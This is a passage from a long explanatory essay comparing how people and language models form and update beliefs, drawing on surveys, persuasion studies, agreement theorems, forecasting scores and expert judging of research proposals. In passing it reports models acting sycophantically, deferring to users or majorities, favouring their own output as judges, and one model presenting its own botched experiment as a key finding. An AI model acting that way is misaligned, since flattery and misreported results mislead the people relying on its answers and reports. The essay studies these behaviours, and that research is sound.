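| Other people | 2.25 (1.25) | 0.006 | 0.064 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.39 (1.01) | 0.203 | 0.310 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.21 (1.22) | 0.213 | 0.283 | 1.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.10 (0.93) | 2.568 | 0.852 | 1.78 |
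| gpt-oss-120b | 1.20 (1.46) | 0.485 | 1.057 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 (1.37) | 0.759 | 1.396 | 2.32 |

Gemma 3 4B has by far the largest KL divergence, but its ratings are hardly further from a random person's than another person's are. Its ratings cluster around 3, and people's ratings vary so much that a second person's rating adds as much disagreement as the model's bias does. Llama 3 8B is closer to a random person than other people are. The reasoning models are about a quarter to a third further away in the two cases shown. These figures pool ratings of different statements, so two people who rated the same statement would probably be closer than 1.77.

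Models look more unusual on broad profiles of values. Zhang and colleagues placed models and 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in a space with ten dimensions, such as security, tradition and achievement. The average distance between people was 0.527. Closed models, which companies offer only as a service, were on average 0.984 from the human average, and open models 0.752. Most models were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. Exceptions included the small Chinese model Hunyuan 7B, at 0.410. The models answered within hundreds of invented scenarios while people took an ordinary survey, which may have added to the gap.

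A respondent's combination of answers can be unusual even when each answer is common. Kumagae and Kaneko treated each respondent as a list of 100 answers and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated respondent, scaled so that a second human sample scores 1.00. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the real percentages and so ignored connections between answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that the connections between models' answers are simpler and more predictable than those between people's. A model that infers the wrong political views from someone's religious views has a different prior over combinations of opinions than people do, even if it agrees with them on how common each opinion is.

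### Is a questionnaire answer a belief?

An answer should stay stable when the question is reworded before it is treated as a belief, and the Primals scores do. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 items, the models' scores moved by an average of only 0.15 points, and scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99. Hints about the desired answer are more of a problem. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that post-training made models more likely to agree with a user's stated view in all four open training pipelines it covers. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a view rose from 19 to 42 points at a single stage.

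A model can give stable answers that contradict each other. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout gave the same answer about 93% of the time when asked a question again, but it contradicted itself on 21% of pairs of opposite personality statements, such as by claiming to be both outgoing and reserved. People contradicted themselves on about 8% of pairs.

Context can change the answers too. Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher had no effect on the Primals scores, but after two copies of a model had exchanged 60 messages on topics they chose, the scores rose on all four scales and moved closer to the human average. A person's view of the world presumably changes less over one conversation. It would therefore be more accurate to say that a model has a prior in a given context, and the prior that matters for a disagreement is the one it has when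 the disagreement begins.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, in which a model believes something if treating the model as a believer helps explain and predict what it does. By that standard, a low score on Safe is only partial evidence of a belief. The model should also give higher probabilities to burglaries and frauds, or advise more caution, than a model with a high score. They propose looking for a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to each scale, then strengthening it to see whether the model's behaviour changes in other situations.

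## Whether models and people respond alike to the same evidence

Surveys and most elicitation experiments show the starting beliefs of a person and a model, but whether the two end up agreeing also depends on how they interpret the evidence. *Change My View?* (2026) reports that the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart use the term "optimistic thesis" for the claim that rational agents who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. The thesis failed for Ruth and the Tom who distrusted the test strips, although both started at 20%. Differences in how people and models interpret evidence can also cancel out and go unnoticed.

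Suppose a person and a model both give a 40% probability to the claim that a new filter has made a well safe. They read a letter from a retired engineer who vouches for the filter, and a mother's account of how her children recovered after the council installed it. Both update as Ruth did with the test strip, by multiplying their odds by a likelihood ratio, but they use different ratios for the documents.

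| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before reading | 40% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of the engineer's letter | 1.5 | 4 |
| Probability after the letter | 50% | 73% |
| Likelihood ratio of the mother's account | 3 | 1.1 |
| Probability after both documents | 75% | 75% |

They are 23 points apart after the letter but agree again after the second document. A researcher who compared only their first and last answers would conclude that they treat evidence alike.

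*The Complexity of Agreement* points out that agents with a common prior would also agree on the probability of each way of parsing an ambiguous sentence and each way of weighing evidence. No survey covers all of that, so researchers have to observe how people and models update their beliefs.

### Which arguments change a view

Users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. They told each of eight models to play the poster, showed it one reply at a time, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

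They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model and the poster agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Since half of the replies had earned a delta, $p_e$ is 50% however often a model answers yes. GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa, 0.178, meaning it agreed with the poster 59% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.079, and agreed 54% of the time.

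The models agreed with one another more than with people, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548, but they made quite different mistakes. GLM-4.7 kept the poster's view after 62% of the replies that had changed the poster's mind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped that view after 75% of the replies that had not.

The models could judge arguments just as a typical person does and still produce these results, and Chen and colleagues had no second human reader to compare them with. Suppose that half of all replies would each persuade 60% of posters and the other half would each persuade 40%. A reader who always knew which replies were stronger would correctly predict an individual poster's reaction only 60% of the time, for a kappa of 0.2, but two such readers would always agree with each other, for a kappa of 1. Some of the labels are also unreliable, because a reply without a delta may have changed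 the poster's mind later in the discussion.

The analysis of what made replies succeed is more informative, because it compares average tendencies. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But replies that used different vocabulary from the post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of people and 24% of models. This was the largest gap, though it comes from only about 60 replies. Agreement was about as low for posts about facts as for posts about values or policies, so the differences can't all be due to values.

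### Predicting how individuals will update

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each simulated update to a particular person. They asked 391 people in Britain about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then predicted each participant's second rating and ranking. The models received the same comments, along with the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, and demographic and personality profile.

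| Model | Average error in the second rating | Average of person's rating minus model's | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | −0.02 | −0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.019 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.06 | −0.023 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.12 | −0.036 |

Only Llama's ratings were significantly too high or too low on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. GPT-5 mini, for example, was almost exactly right on average but had the second-largest typical error. Even the smaller errors are hard to judge, because many people kept their first rating, so a program that always predicted no change would often have been right.

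The models predicted changes more often than people made them, but mostly of only one point. People tended either not to change or to change by more. The models' shifts were slightly larger on average and varied less in size than people's, which had a standard deviation of 0.87.

The wording of the statement also affected some models' predictions more than people's responses. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. People's support for a universal basic income fell by 0.43 points with the positive wording and 0.36 points with the negated wording. Gemini 3 Flash predicted falls of 0.54 and 0.05 points.

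The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings of the comments match, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 on average when they are unrelated. By this measure, the models could not predict which comments a given participant would find convincing. However, people disagreed widely with each other about the comments, so another person might also have predicted poorly. Each model tended to rank the same comments highly regardless of which participant it was simulating.

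When the models had to guess the first ratings as well, all six failed to reproduce people's second ratings. Demographic and personality details did not consistently help, and they mattered far less than knowing what a particular person believed beforehand.

### A model's own response

In both studies, the models predicted or acted out how someone else's views would change. This doesn't show how the models themselves would respond to the evidence.

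The models' answers depend a good deal on the role they are given. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with the models as outside observers who predicted whether the poster had changed their view. All eight models were harder to persuade in this role. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 17% of the replies that had failed to change the poster's view, down from 75% when it played the poster, and its answers in the two roles matched only 41% of the time. Chen and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, since a model that plays the poster has to answer the challenger directly. Neither role shows whether the model itself found the argument convincing.

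*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses a more suitable procedure. It asks a model for its own position on a scale from 0 to 100, gives it a task, and then asks again. It also checks whether the model's behaviour changes along with its answers. Researchers could compare models with people by giving both the same evidence between the two questions. Vitali and Banaji's study of doctors and nurses came close to this, and found that the models differed from people more in their likelihoods than in their priors.

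### What a record of a conversation can prove

If a person and a model discuss a question for long enough, the record of their conversation might show that they have no common prior. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, found a test for this that uses only the probabilities the two agents announce. Using the no-betting theorem instead would require knowing everything about both agents' beliefs and information.

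In their setting, Ruth and Tom state their probabilities for the same event at the same time, update on what they hear, and repeat this without end. Let $r_k$ and $t_k$ be their announcements in round $k$. Assume that all the announcements stay at least some fixed distance away from 0 and 1, and that each person's announcements, taken alone, could come from someone learning by Bayes' rule. The conversation is then consistent with a common prior if and only if the gaps add up to a finite total:

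$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} |r_k - t_k| < \infty$$

| Gap between Ruth and Tom in successive rounds | Total | Consistent with a common prior? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, and so on, halving each time | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, and so on | Infinite | No |
| 0.2 in every round | Infinite | No |

The middle row simplifies an example by Di Tillio and colleagues in which both people's announcements converge to about 31%, but too slowly for people with a common prior. Passing the test doesn't prove that two people have a common prior, because people with different priors could produce the same announcements.

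Suppose Ruth says 0.6 and Tom says 0.4 in every round. Each is consistent alone, but they can't have a common prior. Two people with a common prior differ only in their information, so taking Ruth's statements from odd rounds and Tom's from even rounds should give a sequence that a single learner could produce. Here the sequence is 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and so on, and a learner can't keep changing their mind by that much forever.

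One can calculate how unlikely such a conversation is. As Aaronson's argument showed, people with a common prior expect each other's next estimate to equal their own current one on average. When Ruth says 0.6, the chance that Tom will next say 0.4 or less is therefore at most 2/3, since even if he said 1 the rest of the time, the average would be only 0.6. After Tom says 0.4, the chance that Ruth will next say 0.6 or more is also at most 2/3. So the probability that Ruth stays at 0.6 or above and Tom at 0.4 or below for $n$ rounds is at most

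$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{n-1}$$

This is 20% for five rounds, 2.6% for ten and 0.05% for twenty. It reaches zero only if the conversation never ends. The theorem excludes conversations that had probability zero from the start, because almost any announcements could fit a common prior if such conversations were allowed.

Real transcripts are finite, and any finite part of a conversation fits some common prior, with one exception. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives examples that sound absurd, such as two people who each say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. This can be rational because repeating an estimate conveys information, as when Tom learned from Ruth's second "1/3" that well 4 was safe. The paper shows how to build a suitable prior for any such record, working backwards from the last announcement and adding states that each earlier announcement would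 have ruled out.

The exception is when one agent gives a probability of 0 or 1, because another agent with the same prior must then immediately agree. If a model says 100% and a person then says 95%, they do not share a prior, if we take both figures literally. Such transcripts would be easy to collect, since Claude gave a posterior of exactly 100% every time in one version of Vitali and Banaji's experiment. But "100%" may just be a rounded 99.7%, in which case the transcript doesn't rule out a common prior.

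### Applying the test to a person and a model

The $(2/3)^{n-1}$ limit is a more practical test than the infinite sum. It applies to any common prior, and it still holds if the two parties exchange arguments along with their numbers. A researcher would have to choose the thresholds and the number of rounds in advance, because thousands of transcripts will include some long deadlocks by chance. Thresholds also allow for noise, which the infinite sum does not. If a model's answers vary at random by a point or two, the gaps will never add up to a finite total, whatever its prior.

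The person and the model would both need to remember the whole conversation and give honest probabilities for one precisely defined event in every round. The question should keep the same format throughout. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) notes that models' assessments of their own correctness depend on the format of the question and the size of the model.

If a person and a model clearly failed the test, they might have different priors, or one of them might not be updating by Bayes' rule. Passing would be even less informative, because a model that gave way to every user would always pass.

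### Do exchanged estimates converge?

No published experiment appears to have had a person and a model exchange probabilities for the same event until both stopped changing their answers. Existing experiments cover only parts of such an exchange.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to an AI system's advice when they don't know how the system produces it. Their 377 American participants looked at photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw a recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of initial and revised answers, participants moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the recommendation.

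People moved furthest when the advice contradicted an extreme first answer. Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio predicts the opposite, since a ratio of 3 raises 50% to 75% but 5% only to 14%. After an "Over 21" recommendation, people who were already at about 62% or higher hardly moved, as though they took the advice to mean only that they should lean that way. The same patterns appeared among participants who knew how accurate the system was. So even if a model and a person begin with the same probability, the model's advice may not have the effect Bayes' rule predicts.

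Other studies give mixed evidence on whether people defer too much. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people revised their forecasts after receiving advice. On average, they moved 38% and 41% of the way towards two AI advisers and 44% of the way towards a human expert. Kovach and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI advice too little weight. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news using a GPT model's labels and explanations. Their agreement with the reference label rose from 68% to 76% when the model's label matched it and fell from 26% to 18% when the model's label did not. The explanations moved people by 8 points in both cases, which suggests deference more than a careful check of the reasoning.

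Researchers have also given models other forecasters' estimates. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts, saw the median forecast of a human crowd and could then revise their own. This is close to half of an Aumann-style conversation, but the prompt also told the models that single forecasters find it difficult to beat a crowd. A model that moved towards the crowd might have been reasoning well or just following the prompt's suggestion. The prompt in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) is more neutral. It gives each model two other models' forecasts and reasons, and says that the model need not change its own forecast.

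Deference is easier to distinguish from reasoning when the other respondents are wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conformed to an incorrect majority 13.3% of the time when they answered immediately and 6.7% when they reasoned first. Models that answered immediately conformed more often when the majority was labelled as part of their own group, but the label made no significant difference when they reasoned first. Pohl and colleagues cite a study by Rieger and Roesler in which ChatGPT moved towards advice far more readily than people did and rarely kept its first estimate.

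In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave eight small open models a starting probability for a claim and a message stating another agent's probability, then read each model's revised probability from its token probabilities. Over 73,080 exchanges, the models often did not settle between the two figures. For example, a model that starts at 40% and is given a message stating 60% might move past it to 65%, or away from it to 35%.

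Two people can be right to end up more confident together than either was alone. If both start at 50% and independent evidence takes each of them to 70%, their combined evidence justifies 84%. A steady drift in one direction is harder to defend, because a Bayesian can't expect in advance to become more confident. Dhayalkar used the measured responses of eight models to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the models, the populations became confident of false claims regardless of how he connected the agents. He attributes this to a bias towards assent that accumulates with each exchange. If he is right, these populations converge without reasoning their way to agreement. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so this may not be true of current assistants.

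*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a real conversation between a person and a model. Thirty medical students and GPT-4 Turbo separately answered multiple-choice questions, discussed some of them in an open chat, and answered again. The experiment measured confidence but didn't have the partners exchange probabilities. Both the students and the model became more accurate, and groups of three students also improved. In both kinds of group, one member was often right where another was unsure, and both people and models switched answers more often when their confidence was low. This looks more like a sensible use of evidence than simple deference.

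Pairs of stronger models, drawn from Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, converged without this benefit. The weaker partner's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.0%, but the better partner's fell from 80.3% to 77.7%. The experiments also used different questions, languages and procedures, so the difference in participants may not fully explain the contrast with the students.

Conversation with a model can also bring people closer to each other. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to share. People who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with an AI system first. The system was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. But it improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer, and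 a version prompted to be more sycophantic brought people together less. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore attribute the convergence to the information in the conversations. They didn't measure whether people moved closer to the model's own view.

People and models in a group can influence each other. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and models had to agree on how to describe things. When a group had only a few models, the models adapted to the people and helped them reach a consensus. With more models, agreement became unstable. When models dominated, the group agreed again, but on the models' descriptions. The descriptions were conventions with no true answer, so the result may not apply to probabilities.

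Even honest Bayesians with a common prior can agree before they have combined what they know. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) studies when this can happen. Suppose Ruth and Tom each see one of two tossed coins and want to know whether the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although their two observations together would reveal the answer. This can't happen if their evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, as with separate test strips dipped in the same well. In that case, near-agreement on the probability means that they have nearly pooled their evidence.

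## Disagreement in forecasts and expert judgements

Most records of people and models judging the same real questions contain only their final answers, such as forecasts of an election or scores for a research proposal. These answers are posteriors, so two of them may differ because the priors differed, because one side had read something the other hadn't, or because one side made a mistake. One advantage of these records over laboratory problems is that forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong.

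### What forecasting scores leave open

ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions about future events. Expert forecasters and members of the public have also answered its questions. It ranks them all by accuracy, using a version of the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

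Two forecasters can have the same Brier score and still disagree on every forecast. Suppose Ruth gives well A a 90% chance of passing its next inspection and well B a 50% chance, while a model gives A 50% and B 90%. If both wells pass, Ruth and the model each have a mean Brier score of 0.13, although their forecasts differed by 40 percentage points on each well.

Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be two forecasters' Brier scores on the same questions, and let $C$ be the average product of their errors, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. Then

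$$\text{average squared gap} = B_1 + B_2 - 2C$$

$C$ can't be negative, because both forecasts are too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. It also can't exceed $\sqrt{B_1B_2}$. The typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) therefore lies between $|\sqrt{B_1}-\sqrt{B_2}|$ and $\sqrt{B_1+B_2}$. If an expert scores 0.08 and a model scores 0.10, their typical gap could be anything from 3 to 42 percentage points. Leaderboard scores showing that a model has caught up with the experts can therefore give almost no information about whether it agrees with them.

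In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a crowd of twelve models was not significantly less accurate than 925 human forecasters on 31 yes-or-no questions. But the models' average forecast was significantly above 50%, even though the questions resolved "yes" and "no" almost equally often. The models therefore leaned systematically toward "yes", which the accuracy comparison did not reveal.

Measuring the typical gap between a model and a person requires individual forecasts made on the same day, so that neither has seen later news. The model should also be compared with individual people, not only with their median, because a model that always gave the median forecast would otherwise seem to agree with people perfectly, however much they differed among themselves.

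### Judging research proposals

Expert judgements often have no outcome to check, so researchers score models by whether they agree with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to assess each proposal alone and another four to discuss it.

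Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer for each. They estimate that other researchers match this answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

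The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored 41%. If all 19 had guessed at random on the 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60% and the worst about 40%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, when it could see those questions. The results for most of the other models are consistent with guessing at random which proposals the researchers would prefer.

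Strength in other areas did not help much. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% could be bad luck, because with only 92 pairs a score has to fall to about 40% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A model that simply lacked judgement would average 50%. To score reliably below that, it would have to detect something the researchers care about and choose the opposite.

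Baig and colleagues also report how two models did on the pairs where the other researchers agreed with the correct answer and where they didn't. We can calculate from these figures how often each model agreed with either group. The table covers the 79 pairs on which the other researchers had a majority view.

| | Agreement with the researcher who set the answer | Agreement with the other researchers |
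|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 80% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 54% |

On these proposals, the researchers' judgements were clearly closer to one another than to either model's. This may not hold for research proposals in general, because only pairs with a clear preference were chosen. On the unfiltered proposals, one researcher's opinion predicted another's barely better than chance.

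A model can also be right when it disagrees with experts, but a benchmark that scores agreement would penalise it as heavily as if it were wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares what models and people choose to work on. It gave AI agents a research area's literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers the same community published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the community's research directions than its concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that the unusual ideas were weaker, not that people had overlooked them. That is plausible, but experts may also rate an idea lower because it doesn't fit their own priors, and ratings of expected success can't show which explanation is right.

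### Mistakes and self-preference

Some disagreements arise because one party misreads the evidence, not because the parties have different priors. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person reading the same results would conclude that the experiment was badly set up, and so would form a different opinion of the tested models.

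The best models met 65% of the requirements and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. In a later round, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Models also tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. This may be because they apply consistent standards that differ from people's. Suppose Tom thinks that a good report on a well should list every measurement, and Ruth thinks that it should lead with the conclusion. If each writes a report to their own standard, Tom will prefer his even if he doesn't know who wrote which. One could test this explanation by having the model judge a second model's work, and by asking people to rewrite the model's output so that its style no longer identifies it. If the preference depends on the style, the model is favouring something superficial.

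In either case, self-preference makes a model a poor judge of disagreements between people and models. For example, a model used to select training examples may favour those that resemble its own answers, and its successor's judgements would then differ even more from people's.

### Are models closer to one another than to people?

Models from different companies share much of their training text, and many learn from text that other models wrote, so one would expect them to share mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

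According to the formula for the gap between forecasters, those with identical Brier scores can still disagree, and they disagree less when their errors match more closely. Suppose two models and a person each have a Brier score of 0.10. If the average product of the two models' errors is 0.09, the typical gap between the models is 14 points. If the average product is 0.06 for the person and either model, the typical gap between the person and that model is 28 points. The models are then closer to each other than to the person, although all three have the same score.

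In 18 of the pairs in TASTE, both proposals answered the same question. When the models could see that question, 16 of the 19 did worse than chance, all scoring 36% or less. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which come from rival companies, each matched the researchers' answers in only 22% of these pairs. Each was wrong in the other 78%, so with only two options they must have made the same wrong choice in at least 56%. They therefore agreed with each other at least two and a half times as often as either agreed with the researchers. Other researchers matched the researchers' answers on these pairs 82% of the time.

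The models' written reasons point to a shared cause. The models were told, as the researchers were, not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question. They did so anyway in 42% of their justifications for these pairs, compared with 5% for pairs that answered different questions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the five models they examined most closely improved by 17 percentage points on average. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation because so many models made the same error and it partly disappeared once the question was hidden.

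This fits the ChangeMyView finding that models agreed with one another more than with people about which replies were persuasive. But none of these results shows that models form a separate cluster on every subject. Shared errors come partly from the questions themselves. If a question is misleading or its official answer is wrong, people will tend to make the same mistake as the models, and an unexpected event will make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. To show that models are closer to one another than to people, a study has to count how often two people share an error and how often a person and a model do, on the same questions. TASTE comes close to this for a narrow task. For forecasts, a study would compare the average product of the two forecasters' errors for each kind of pair.

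Shared training data also matters for anyone who consults several models. When three models reach the same conclusion because they learned from the same articles, the third may add almost no evidence, whereas a third independent expert who agreed would add a good deal.

### Telling priors from information and ability

In TASTE, Baig and colleagues recorded discussions between researchers and used a language model to sort their reasons for disagreeing. The reasons were mixed, even among specialists who had read the same two pages.

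| Reason for disagreement | Share | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Priors, or past experience |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Values |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Ability or attention |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Information |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Interpretation |
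| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Interpretation of the task |
| Other | 19% | – |

On a generous reading, priors account for less than a quarter of the disagreements. A researcher who expects a technique to generalise badly may have watched it fail, and whether that counts as a prior or as information depends on how the two are defined. The same ambiguity applies to what a model learned in training.

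Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Across all levels of confidence, researchers' agreement with those in the other discussion pair was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. It rose only for judgements held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. If the remaining disagreement came only from misreadings and missing facts, discussion should have removed it. Either 12 minutes per question was too short, or much of the disagreement was of a kind that facts don't settle.

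To separate these causes for a person and a model, a study would have to change one thing at a time, as Baig and colleagues did when they hid the question. Suppose a person gives a 30% chance that the council will close a well this year and a model gives 60%.

Random variation is the first explanation to check, because it is the easiest to rule out. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 points. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), which has a separate category for unstable choices, only 9 of 19 results for Gemini 3 Flash stayed the same when the goal was removed from the prompt. If a model's probability changes from 60% to 35% when the question is reworded, there may be no stable disagreement to explain.

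If the answer is stable, the researcher should give both parties the same file of documents and not let them search for more. If the gap then shrinks to a few points, most of it came from differences in information. If the gap remains, the researcher can ask each party factual questions about the file to catch misreadings, then ask how probable each document would have been if the council did plan to close the well and if it didn't. Parties who give similar answers to this but still disagree about the closure probably started with different priors, like Ruth and the Tom who began at 5%. That conclusion would be stronger if the researcher had also asked for their probabilities before giving them the file.

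Outcomes help less than one might hope. Over a few hundred such questions they would show whose probabilities were more accurate, but a forecaster with a bad prior and one who reads evidence badly can end up with the same record. Nor does it help to check whether combining the two forecasts improves them. The Brier score of the average forecast is

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2} - \frac{\text{average squared gap}}{4}$$

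so averaging Ruth's forecasts for wells A and B with the model's lowers the score from 0.13 to 0.09. The formula contains only the size of the gap, and the improvement is the same whether the gap came from priors, information or carelessness.
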